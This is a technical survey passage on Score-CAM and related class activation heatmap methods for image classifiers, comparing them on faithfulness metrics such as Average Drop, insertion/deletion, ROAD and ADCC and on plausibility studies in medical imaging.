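Score-CAM is also useful when gradients are unavailable. Software that runs trained networks on phones and other devices often supports only forward passes, which rules out Grad-CAM and the faster variants that use gradients. Score-CAM still needs the activation maps to make the masks and build the heatmap.

| Method | What the user must be able to do |
|---|---|
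| RISE | Submit images and read the class scores |
| Score-CAM, Faster Score-CAM, Cluster-CAM | Also read the activation maps |
| Ablation-CAM, Recipro-CAM | Read and change the activation maps, then run the later layers |
| CAM | Read the activation maps and the linear layer's parameters |
| Grad-CAM, CF-CAM | Read the activation maps and compute gradients |
| gScoreCAM, Group-CAM | Read the activation maps, compute gradients and submit masked images |
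| LFI-CAM | Modify and train the network |

Score-CAM needs activation maps, so it cannot explain the output of an online service that accepts a photograph and returns only class scores. RISE can, because it generates its masks at random. Chen and colleagues describe RISE as a black-box version of Score-CAM. RISE was slower than Score-CAM in both columns of the table that include it, but it is the only method in the table that would work on such a service.

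## Faithfulness: whether the heatmap shows what the network used

A heatmap is faithful if it marks the regions that led the network to its score. For an ordinary trained classifier, nobody knows which regions those are. The photograph's label doesn't reveal them, because a network may recognise a cow by the grass around it, and a faithful heatmap would then mark the grass. Researchers therefore usually test a heatmap indirectly, by using it to alter the image and running the network again. Eshghi and colleagues describe evaluation as a persistent source of disagreement in this field. For example, Score-CAM does much better than Grad-CAM on some tests and worse on others.

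### Masking the image and removing pixels

Average Drop, which many of the comparisons above used, and Average Increase both come from the Grad-CAM++ paper. Let $Y_i$ be the target class's probability for the whole image $i$, and $O_i$ its probability when the finished heatmap, rescaled to values between 0 and 1, masks the image. Over $N$ images,

$$\text{Average Drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}\qquad\text{Average Increase}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[O_i>Y_i]$$

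where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If masking lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the image contributes a drop of 25%. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 contributes 50%, so images about which the network is unsure can weigh heavily in the average. If the probability rises, the drop is zero and the image counts towards Average Increase, however small the rise.

The insertion and deletion tests, from the RISE paper, add or remove the heatmap's highest-ranked pixels first. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image. Each test's score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels altered, which is roughly the average probability over the process. Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so a method can't improve its score by making the whole heatmap brighter.

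Wang and colleagues ran all four tests on 2,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16. For the first two, they blacked out half of each image's pixels, which limits how much a method can gain by marking a large area. For the other two, they removed or added 1% of the pixels at a time.

| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
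|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.8% | 19.6% | 0.357 | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5% | 18.9% | 0.346 | 0.082 |
| Score-CAM | 31.5% | 30.6% | 0.386 | 0.077 |

Score-CAM came first on every measure, and its lead was much larger on the first two. RISE, which makes far more queries, had an Average Drop of 47.0%, about the same as Grad-CAM's.

These figures are of little use outside the experiment that produced them. The papers discussed here all tested Score-CAM on ImageNet with VGG-16, yet they report Average Drops from 26% to 90%, so the rest of the set-up can affect the score far more than the choice of method.

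### How closely the tests resemble the method

Score-CAM bases the weight of map $k$ on $f^c(X\odot H^k)$, and Average Drop depends on the same score with the finished heatmap $L$ as the mask, $f^c(X\odot L)$. Score-CAM therefore gives the most weight to the maps that would do best on Average Drop if each were the whole heatmap, so their sum is likely to do well too. Grad-CAM, by contrast, never runs the network on a masked image. Insertion also resembles Score-CAM's weighting, since its early steps show the network little except the hottest region.

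*Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong this connection can be. It describes a program that tries many formulas for the weights, built from gradients, Score-CAM's masked-image scores and Ablation-CAM's weights, and keeps the one that does best on a measure the user has chosen. For insertion on VGG-16, the best formula the program found was Score-CAM's masked-image score by itself. Both that score and the insertion test are based on showing regions to the network. For deletion, which removes regions, the best formulas for VGG-16 and VGG-19 always included Ablation-CAM's weight, which is also based on removal.

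This resemblance does not guarantee that Score-CAM will score higher. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tested 3,925 images from ten ImageNet classes, using versions of insertion and deletion in which higher scores are better. On VGG-16, Score-CAM scored 0.142 on insertion, against 0.096 for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on both tests, with 0.544 against 0.535 for insertion and 0.608 against 0.602 for deletion. This fits the earlier result that Grad-CAM's heatmap divides the logit exactly among the cells on a network like ResNet-50. But the Fusion-CAM experiments of Dekdegue and colleagues, described earlier, put Score-CAM slightly ahead on ResNet-50, so neither method is consistently better on that network.

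A method built to do well on a test could still be the more faithful one if the test measures faithfulness, but there is good reason to doubt that Average Drop does.

### Fake-CAM and the ADCC score

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fake-CAM, a deliberately meaningless heatmap. It gives every pixel the value 1 except the top left one, which gets 0. Masking an image with it removes only that pixel, so the class probability hardly changes. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and six networks, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of between 0.15% and 0.38%. The best result of any real method was 5.37%.

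Fake-CAM also had an Average Increase of 42 to 48%. Removing one corner pixel changes the probability by a tiny amount, which is about as likely to be positive as negative, and the measure counts every rise equally. (Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beat every real method on this measure too, but in their results Score-CAM was ahead on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101.)

They proposed a combined score that also takes two other properties into account. Coherency measures whether the heatmap stays the same when the method runs again on the masked image. It is the correlation between the two heatmaps, rescaled from the range between −1 and 1 to the range between 0 and 1. Complexity is the average value of the heatmap's pixels, so a heatmap that marks a small area has a low complexity. The combined score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of the three properties, each expressed so that 1 is best:

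$$\text{ADCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Score-CAM on VGG-16 had a coherency of 0.938, a complexity of 0.203 and an Average Drop of 0.261, which gives an ADCC of 0.817. ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any one of its parts is close to zero. One of those parts is 1 minus complexity. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, so its ADCC is almost 0.

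The table gives Grad-CAM's result first in each entry and Score-CAM's second, all on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Network | Average Drop (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.4 / 26.1 | 19.6 / 47.0 | 11.1 / 9.5 | 15.7 / 20.3 | 53.5 / 81.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 42.9 / 12.8 | 41.5 / 46.0 | 13.4 / 10.8 | 23.0 / 41.8 | 70.0 / 77.3 |
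| ResNet-50 | 33.0 / 8.6 | 48.5 / 54.2 | 17.5 / 13.3 | 22.2 / 42.1 | 75.3 / 78.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 29.4 / 7.2 | 47.5 / 59.6 | 18.7 / 14.6 | 22.5 / 42.0 | 76.4 / 78.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.1 / 7.2 | 50.3 / 57.9 | 20.7 / 15.6 | 25.6 / 46.9 | 76.1 / 75.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 24.1 / 5.4 | 61.0 / 63.6 | 20.5 / 17.3 | 25.5 / 46.8 | 77.6 / 75.6 |

Score-CAM is far ahead on Average Drop for every network. When complexity is also counted, its lead shrinks to a few points on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and Grad-CAM is ahead on both ResNeXt networks. Score-CAM's heatmaps were almost twice as bright as Grad-CAM's on every network except VGG-16. A brighter heatmap leaves more of the image visible, so part of Score-CAM's success on Average Drop has the same cause as Fake-CAM's.

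The brightness may result from Score-CAM's positive weights. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, reconstructed images from single late channels of four networks and found that each reconstruction retained much of the whole scene. For a given class, the sum of the channels with positive parameters showed both the object and its background, as did the sum of those with negative parameters. The picture concentrated on the object only when the two sums were combined, because much of the background cancelled out. Softmax weights are all positive, so they don't allow this cancellation. The link to Score-CAM is indirect, though, because Shu combined reconstructed images, not activation maps.

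The insertion and deletion columns are better evidence for Score-CAM. It won both tests on all six networks, and brightness alone doesn't improve the score on either. But its lead on VGG-16 looks suspiciously large. Grad-CAM's insertion score there was 19.6, below Fake-CAM's 35.7, even though nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied and therefore ranked arbitrarily. Wang and colleagues found only a small gap between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM on the same network. Something in the later experiment, such as its implementation of Grad-CAM, may have worsened Grad-CAM's results on VGG-16, which would also inflate Score-CAM's 28-point lead on ADCC.

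An uninformative heatmap can easily score well on ADCC. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested one in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, setting every pixel to 0.5 except for one at 0 and one at 1. Masking an image with this heatmap only halves the contrast, which most networks tolerate well. The heatmap's complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 because it is the same for every image. If the Average Drop is close to zero, the ADCC is about $3/(1+2+1)=0.75$, the same as Grad-CAM's score on ResNet-50. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, the heatmap did about as well as real methods on both Average Drop and ADCC.

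### Images unlike the training data

Insertion and deletion, like Score-CAM's own masks, produce images unlike the training data, and the class probability may fall for that reason alone. A heatmap with scattered high values can therefore score well on deletion because removing those pixels damages the image quickly, whether or not the heatmap finds the important region.

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) found this in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*. They compared 14 explanation methods on five networks and three image sets (ImageNet, pet photographs and chest X-rays), and included a heatmap of random numbers as a check. Averaged over the 15 combinations of network and image set, the random heatmap scored better on deletion than both Grad-CAM and Score-CAM.

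| Test | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Random heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.310 | 0.337 | 0.302 |
| Insertion into a black image (higher is better) | 0.694 | 0.661 | 0.302 |
| Insertion into a blurred image (higher is better) | 0.786 | 0.764 | 0.528 |
| Undoing a perturbation (higher is better) | 0.477 | 0.492 | 0.281 |

The last row shows results from their own test, which avoids large changes to the image. It first moves every colour value up or down by one step out of 255, whichever should lower the class score according to the gradient. People can't see the difference, but it is usually enough to change the network's classification. It then restores the original pixels in the heatmap's order and measures how quickly the probability recovers. In all 15 combinations, the random heatmap came last and the output of a simple edge detector came second to last, as they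 should. On the deletion test, the random heatmap came last only twice.

Grad-CAM did better than Score-CAM in the first three rows and slightly worse in the fourth. All the gaps are small compared with the variation between combinations, so neither method has a clear advantage here. This still contradicts the six wins out of six that Poppi and colleagues reported for Score-CAM on insertion and deletion. The new test may have its own bias, because it damages the image using the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the two methods that did best on it, SmoothGrad and plain gradients, build their heatmaps from that same gradient.

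A less drastic remedy is to fill the gaps more carefully. ROAD, short for Remove And Debias, replaces each removed pixel with a blend of its surroundings plus some noise, so the altered image has no black holes with sharp edges. It removes pixels in two orders, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. For a set $K$ of fractions of the image, the score is

$$\text{ROAD}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\Big(f^c(X_k^{\text{least}})-f^c(X_k^{\text{most}})\Big)$$

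where $X_k^{\text{least}}$ is the image without its least relevant pixels and $X_k^{\text{most}}$ the image without its most relevant ones. Domeniconi and colleagues removed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. A faithful heatmap should get a high score, because losing the least relevant pixels should do little harm. If the filling lowers the probability by the same amount in both orders, the subtraction removes that effect.

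*H-Sets* (2026), which introduces a method for finding groups of pixels that act together, removes pixels only in the order that starts with the most relevant. It uses ROAD instead of insertion and deletion, which introduce artefacts, and instead of an older test that retrains the network after each removal, because retraining takes so much computation. The values that replace the removed pixels can change how even good methods rank. On breast MRI scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that Grad-CAM and a transformer method were consistently the best two on deletion, but which came first depended on the replacement values.

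ROAD, like insertion and deletion, depends only on the order of the pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues took a Grad-CAM++ heatmap and raised its values to the power of one eighth, which makes nearly all of them bright. The order stayed the same and so did the ROAD score, at 0.71. They therefore proposed ARCC, which is ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop:

$$\text{ARCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

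Brightening the heatmap lowered its ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63. The heatmap with 0.5 everywhere also gets a low ARCC. Its pixels all have the same value, so ranking them by relevance is meaningless, and removing the "most" relevant ones does about as much damage as removing the "least" relevant. This gives a ROAD score near zero, which pulls the mean down.

### Shapes on irrelevant backgrounds

A more direct way to judge both heatmaps and the tests of them is to construct images where we know which part the network must use. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, and trained networks to name the shape. All six classes used the same backgrounds, so the background could not help. Since the networks still reached about 99% accuracy, they must have used the shape, and a faithful heatmap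 should mark only that.

With the answer known, one can check which of the tests deserves trust. Domeniconi and colleagues applied ten explanation methods, including Score-CAM, to four networks. They measured how closely each heatmap matched the true shape, then how well each test's scores followed that match. ARCC followed it best. Average Drop, the measure on which Score-CAM has its largest leads, followed it worst. It also came last on a second artificial dataset, of cartoon birds with removable parts. (Their printed formula for Average Drop divides by the masked image's probability instead of the original's. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 would then count as 300% instead of 75%, so this is probably a misprint.)

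They then used ARCC to compare methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. The target layer was the last one in each network's first stage, where the activation maps are detailed but respond to simple patterns such as edges.

| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
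| LayerCAM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Score-CAM with RefineCAM | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Score-CAM did best among the unrefined methods on Swin-Tiny, a transformer, but trailed at least two of them on ConvNeXt-Tiny. It roughly matched Grad-CAM++ on VGG-11 and ResNet-18. LayerCAM, which gives every cell of a map its own weight, beat Score-CAM on all three convolutional networks. RefineCAM, the paper's own addition, multiplies the heatmap from the early layer by the heatmaps from all the later stages, so a region stays bright only if it is bright in all of them. RefineCAM improved Score-CAM considerably on ResNet-18.

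The comparison does not include plain Grad-CAM. The scores also vary widely from image to image, with standard deviations of around 0.3, so small differences between methods are weak evidence about any single heatmap. Few people use Score-CAM on such an early layer, and its ARCC at the last convolutional layer could be quite different.

In an earlier experiment of this type, reported in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2023) did compare plain Grad-CAM with Score-CAM. They placed simple shapes on three kinds of textured background and trained a network on each set of images until its predictions were nearly perfect. They then used two measures to compare each heatmap with the known correct one. The earth mover's distance measures how much heat would have to move, and how far, to turn the heatmap into the correct one. The second measure adds up the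 overlap between the two heatmaps at every pixel.

| Background | Earth mover's distance: Grad-CAM / Score-CAM (lower is better) | Overlap: Grad-CAM / Score-CAM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular lines | 0.225 / 0.257 | 0.084 / 0.075 |
| One wood texture | 0.313 / 0.370 | 0.029 / 0.030 |
| 5,640 different textures | 0.256 / 0.339 | 0.038 / 0.034 |

Grad-CAM's heat was closer to the right place than Score-CAM's on all three backgrounds, but their overlaps were almost equal. Most methods that trace the score back to individual pixels had distances below 0.08, far better than either. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the poor results of class activation methods to the enlargement of a coarse grid, and those of masking methods to images unlike the training data. Score-CAM is a class activation method that also uses masking, so it should have both problems.

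The second explanation doesn't fit Score-CAM very well. On the set with thousands of different backgrounds, the network should learn to ignore them and tolerate masking better, and RISE's distance did fall from over 0.8 to 0.302. But Score-CAM's disadvantage against Grad-CAM was largest on that set. The difference may have more to do with how Score-CAM turns scores into weights, or with the fact that it can't give a map of the background a negative weight.

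### Regions the network cannot use

Some experiments alter the network so that part of the image can't influence the score. Any heat in that part is then certainly wrong, whatever the network has learned.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own final classifier, so the top left photograph's class score depended only on that photograph. The bottom right photograph showed the same class as the top left. If both were terriers, a faithful heatmap for the top left classifier's "terrier" score would mark only the top left terrier.

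Rao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM all marked both terriers, although the network had used only one. A channel that responds to terriers is active in both places, and these methods give its whole map a single weight. LayerCAM avoided the error because it weights each position in the map separately.

Sliding a square across the grid, as in the occlusion method, also gave nearly correct results. Covering the disconnected terrier does not change the score, so that terrier gets no importance. This helps locate the fault in Score-CAM, which can correctly measure how the network responds to a masked image but then wrongly spreads each result over every place where the map is active.

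The same experiments showed how much the choice of layer can distort a comparison. Researchers usually apply class activation methods to the last convolutional layer and pixel-based methods to the whole network, which is harder. When Rao and colleagues applied the methods to the same layer, the differences between some of them almost disappeared.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues built the VGG-16 variant described earlier, in which the bottom 54 rows of pixels cannot influence the output. They tested it on two sets of 100 images, each showing one animal in this bottom strip and another of the same class above it. Each image in the first set combined two ImageNet photographs, while those in the second came from an image generator. They scored each heatmap by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values in the strip, then dividing by the same quantity for the whole image. A faithful heatmap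 scores 0, and a uniform one would score about 49%.

On the joined photographs, the result was 19.9% for Score-CAM, 22.7% for Grad-CAM and 28.8% for Grad-CAM++. On the generated images, it was 18.5% for Score-CAM and 21.6% for Grad-CAM. Score-CAM's advantage is small compared with the variation between images, but it appeared in both sets, even though the method's weights are positive. This may be because Score-CAM queries the network with masked images. If a map is active mainly in the strip, its mask hides most of what the network can use, so the masked image gets a low score and the map gets a low weight. Grad-CAM's slope for the same map depends on the map's connections in the upper rows, even if the map is inactive there.

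Opti-CAM, also in the comparison, searches for the weights that maximise the class score of the masked image, and so optimises almost exactly what Average Drop measures. It placed 32.7% in the strip, more than Grad-CAM or Score-CAM. This is further evidence that a method can do well on Average Drop while marking regions the network doesn't use.

HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell's activation by that cell's own gradient, scored exactly 0. But it left the lower 61% of the image blank, while the true blind strip covers only 24%. The network had no connections from the lower nine of the fourteen rows of cells, so the pixels just above the strip influenced the output only through higher cells, whose values depend on a wide area of the image.

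### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some popular explanation methods produce nearly the same picture for a trained network as for one with random parameters. Such a picture resembles the output of an edge detector and doesn't show what the network learned. They proposed testing a method by replacing the network's learned parameters with random ones, and the method fails if its heatmap doesn't change.

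Wang and colleagues applied the check to Score-CAM. They randomised the network from the last layer backwards and published the heatmaps at each stage. The heatmaps changed visibly, so the team concluded that Score-CAM passes, as Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ do, and that its heatmaps can therefore reflect the quality of the network. They judged the change by eye and reported no measurement of it.

The formula suggests that the randomisation check is easy to pass. The heatmap is $\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k$, and randomising can alter either the weights or the activation maps. Once it reaches the target layer or any earlier one, the maps change. An unweighted average of the maps would then also change and pass the check, although it doesn't depend on the target class. A visible change at these stages therefore shows only that the activation maps depend on the network's parameters, and doesn't test the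 weights, which are Score-CAM's contribution.

Randomising only the layers after the target layer is the informative part of the check, because it leaves the activation maps unchanged. Any change in the heatmap must then come from the weights given to those maps.

Even this part of the check can give different results for different images. A random final layer doesn't systematically give the dog mask a higher logit than the grass mask. If its logits for the masked images are close together, the heatmap is close to a plain average of the maps. In the earlier example with logits of 6, 4 and 3, the original heatmap has a correlation of only 0.41 with that average, so randomising the layer would change the heatmap a great deal. With logits of 6.0, 5.8 and 5.7, the correlation is 0.94, so the heatmap would look almost the same for the trained and random classifiers, and Score-CAM would fail the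 check. Grad-CAM's heatmap would probably change more, because random parameters give it weights of both signs.

Wang and colleagues also compared VGG-16's heatmaps before fine-tuning, when its accuracy was 22.0%, and afterwards, when it was 90.1%. The heatmap was more focused after fine-tuning, and they suggest that developers could use heatmaps to check whether training has finished. But fine-tuning can also change the activation maps, and that change alone may explain the more focused heatmap, without any contribution from Score-CAM's weights.

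## Plausibility: object localisation and the judgement of specialists

Suppose most pneumonia cases in a collection of chest X-rays come from one hospital, whose staff place a metal letter in the corner of every image. A network trained on this collection could learn to predict pneumonia from the letter. A faithful heatmap would mark the corner, and a doctor would probably call it wrong. A heatmap that marked the lungs would look convincing but hide the network's reliance on the letter.

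Tests that compare heatmaps with labelled objects or with specialists' opinions measure plausibility, which is how well a heatmap matches what people expect. Plausibility indicates faithfulness only if the network uses the same evidence as people. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps for correctly classified chest X-rays. They rated the heatmaps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average, but noted that nine highlighted visible artefacts. Those nine may be the most useful, because they could indicate that the network relies on something other than disease.

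### The energy-based pointing game

The pointing game described earlier uses only a heatmap's hottest point. Wang and colleagues introduced a version that uses all the heat, called the energy-based pointing game. Its score is the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the box around the labelled object:

$$\text{Proportion}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{box}}L^c_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)}L^c_{ij}}$$

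Suppose the dog's box covers the upper left cell in the earlier example with logits of 6, 4 and 3. That cell holds 3.38 of the heatmap's total of 5.81, so the score is 58%. With logits of 6.0, 5.8 and 5.7, the score falls to 31%, not much above the 25% that a uniform heatmap would get.

Wang and colleagues tested VGG-16 on 500 ImageNet images. On average, 63.7% of Score-CAM's heat fell inside the object's bounding box, compared with 49.3% for Grad-CAM++, 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 36.3% for RISE.

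The choice of images affected these figures. In many ImageNet photographs the object fills most of the picture, so almost any heatmap would score well. Wang and colleagues therefore left out images where the object took up more than half the area, and kept only those with a single box for the target class. This makes the test harder, but the results don't apply to large objects or pictures with several objects of the same class. A uniform heatmap would score the average share of the image that the boxes cover, which could be up to 50%. Wang and colleagues don't report this average, so it is hard to say how far Grad-CAM's 48.1% is above chance.

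The score also depends on contrast. Squaring every value in the first example heatmap leaves the cells in the same order but raises the score from 58% to 81%. Faint heat spread over the background lowers the score. This probably explains RISE's low score, since its heatmaps have some heat almost everywhere.

Results are less consistent in tests that ignore contrast. Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than Score-CAM in Li and colleagues' pointing game, but much lower in Chen and colleagues' box test on CLIP.

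### Tumours, retinas and lungs

Medical images often come with outlines of the diseased area, which are more precise than boxes. In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026) compared heatmaps with outlines of brain tumours on MRI scans. They turned each heatmap into a region by keeping its hottest pixels, and measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.384, Grad-CAM 0.248 and Score-CAM 0.236.

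These figures overstate how well all three methods would work in practice, because Nguezet and colleagues tried different thresholds for each scan and method and kept the one that best matched the true outline. A doctor with a new scan has no such outline to guide the choice. The low overlap is more surprising because the network had also learned to draw tumour outlines as a second task during training.

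Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, measured plausibility and faithfulness on the same networks. Clinicians had marked the lesions in 65 retinal photographs, and chest X-rays came with boxes around signs of pneumonia. Berens divided each image into 33-by-33-pixel patches and counted how many of the 15 that scored highest on the heatmap overlapped the marked areas. To measure faithfulness, Berens ran a deletion test on the same patches.

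| Images and network | Hottest patches that overlap the marked areas: Grad-CAM / Score-CAM (higher is better) | Deletion: Grad-CAM / Score-CAM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, ResNet-50 | 0.37 / 0.22 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| Retina, VGG-16 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.79 / 0.78 |
| Chest X-ray, ResNet-50 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.97 / 0.98 |
| Chest X-ray, VGG-16 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.92 / 0.93 |

On the retinal photographs with VGG-16, Grad-CAM's patches overlapped the clinicians' marks more than twice as often as Score-CAM's, yet the two methods were almost equal on deletion. Guided backpropagation, which traces the score back to individual pixels, had the best deletion result on these photographs with both networks, but with VGG-16 it matched the clinicians' marks less well than Grad-CAM did. Berens suggests that the networks may use signals that clinicians do not see.

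The small size of retinal lesions may also contribute to Score-CAM's poor match on the retina. Because the lesions are small, many masked images may get similar scores, which would make Score-CAM's weights nearly equal.

Some researchers use plausibility to choose between networks. In *A method for brain tumor detection and localization*, Di Giammarco, Santone and colleagues (2026) trained seven networks on brain scans. ResNet-50, DenseNet and MobileNet classified at least 99.8% of the test images correctly, but on an example scan their Grad-CAM heatmaps missed the tumour. The researchers preferred their own small network, CBP_Net, which was 99.3% accurate and produced a heatmap that marked the tumour along with the edge of the skull.

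The difference may come from the size of the activation maps. The scans measured only 100 by 100 pixels, so ResNet-50's last maps would have 4 by 4 cells, while CBP_Net's have 21 by 21. A heatmap made from 16 values can easily miss a tumour that the network has detected.

Di Giammarco and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM and Score-CAM produced nearly identical heatmaps for CBP_Net, with a similarity between 0.93 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the same image. They treat this as a sign of reliability, but both methods add up the same activation maps, so they can agree even when both are wrong.

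### Eleven methods and three veterinarians

In *Comparative evaluation of CAM methods for enhancing explainability in veterinary radiography*, Dusza, Banzato and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to compare eleven methods, including Score-CAM and Grad-CAM. They trained a ResNet-18 on side-view chest X-rays of dogs to recognise nine findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, as well as healthy animals. Three veterinarians with two to more than 15 years of imaging experience then judged 54 sets of heatmaps, each showing a single X-ray with all eleven heatmaps in random order.

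For each set, a veterinarian chose the heatmap with the best colours and the one with the best location, which could be the same heatmap, and rated these favourites from 1 to 5. The veterinarian then rated the other heatmaps from 1 to 5 for how closely they resembled the favourite, which itself got a 5.

The table gives the average resemblance ratings. It includes Eigen-CAM, a method that ignores the target class.

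| Finding | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 2.11 | 2.33 | 3.11 |
| Alveolar pattern (filled air sacs) | 2.11 | 3.36 | 3.25 |
| Bronchial pattern (thickened airways) | 2.31 | 3.03 | 3.17 |
| Interstitial pattern (changes in the tissue between air sacs) | 2.33 | 2.22 | 2.47 |
| Mass | 1.33 | 2.06 | 1.86 |
| Widened gullet | 1.42 | 1.97 | 1.47 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 2.25 | 1.86 | 2.22 |
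| Air around the lungs | 2.69 | 2.61 | 2.53 |
| Medical tube | 2.06 | 2.17 | 2.58 |
| Average | 2.07 | 2.40 | 2.52 |

Score-CAM was rated higher than Grad-CAM for six of the nine findings, but it had the highest rating of all eleven methods only for the alveolar pattern. That was also the only finding for which the difference between Score-CAM and Grad-CAM was statistically significant. The ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.44 for Score-CAM and 1.18 for Grad-CAM.

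Given how the questionnaire worked, Score-CAM's average of 2.40 means that its heatmaps usually looked unlike the favourite, not that the veterinarians thought they were poor. Score-CAM was the favourite more often than any other method, in 31 of 162 choices for colour and 31 of 162 for location. If each of those choices earned it a 5, its average in the remaining cases was only about 1.8, so the veterinarians seem to have either liked Score-CAM's heatmap best or found it quite different from the one they did.

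The scoring also favours methods that resemble one another, since a vote for one raises the ratings of the others. A second ranking, based on how highly the veterinarians rated their favourites, put XGrad-CAM first and Score-CAM second, although XGrad-CAM resembled the other methods least on average.

We can estimate how much of the variation in the ratings is noise. ResNet-18 has a global average pooling (GAP) head, so Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM should produce the same heatmap from the feature maps just before GAP. Their average ratings were 2.07, 1.86 and 2.18. If Dusza and colleagues used those maps, the veterinarians' average ratings for identical heatmaps differed by up to 0.32, almost as much as the 0.33 between Score-CAM and Grad-CAM. For the alveolar pattern, the three ratings differed by up to 0.64, about half of Score-CAM's lead of 1.25 over Grad-CAM, so Score-CAM's advantage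 is more credible for that finding than overall.

Dusza and colleagues infer from middling ratings that no method substantially improved the veterinarians' diagnostic confidence. But the questionnaire covered colour and location, not confidence, and the veterinarians did not make diagnoses with and without heatmaps.

### Eigen-CAM: a plausible heatmap without a class

Eigen-CAM looks for the strongest common pattern in the activation maps. Arrange the activations in a matrix $A$ with one row for each cell and one column for each channel. Singular value decomposition factorises this matrix as $A=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and the heatmap is

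$$L=A\,v_1$$

where $v_1$ is the first column of $V$. Its entries are the weights of the activation maps. Among all lists of weights whose squares add up to 1, this one gives the heatmap with the largest sum of squares, so strong maps and maps that are active in the same places get the most weight. The calculation requires one forward pass and uses neither a class score nor a gradient.

For the dog, ball and grass maps, the weights are 0.73, 0.65 and 0.20, and the heatmap is

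$$\begin{pmatrix}2.93&3.34\\1.13&1.04\end{pmatrix}$$

The ball's cell is the hottest, even if the user wants to know why the network reported a dog. The heatmap would be the same for every class.

Eigen-CAM therefore cannot explain why the network reported an alveolar rather than a bronchial pattern in an X-ray. The veterinarians still rated it above both Score-CAM and Grad-CAM on average. EigenGradCAM, a version that does use the class, was only 0.05 points higher. These ratings seem to reward heatmaps that cover the right part of the body, which a method can do without any information about the decision. (The network learned its patterns from the same nine findings, so it isn't surprising that the strongest pattern often covers the heart or lungs.)

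A study of bowel polyps found an even larger advantage for Eigen-CAM. *endoExplain* (Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco, 2026) took 172 polyp images that a network scored at least 0.90 and checked whether each heatmap's hottest point lay inside the polyp. The hottest point lay outside the polyp in 4.1% of images for Eigen-CAM, 5.8% for HiResCAM and 50.6% for Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM's heatmaps might be faithful to the network even where they miss the polyp. Of the 721 polyp images in the training set, 702 showed polyps that doctors had lifted and stained with dye. All 18 of the network's false alarms on the test set were images of dyed tissue without a polyp. The network may have learned to detect dye or something associated with it, in which case a faithful heatmap need not peak inside an ordinary polyp. But the gap between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM is suspicious. The network, EfficientNet-B0,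 has a GAP head, so the two methods should produce the same heatmap when applied to the feature maps just before GAP. The choice of layer or a difference between the programs may have caused many of Grad-CAM's misses.

### Two dermatologists

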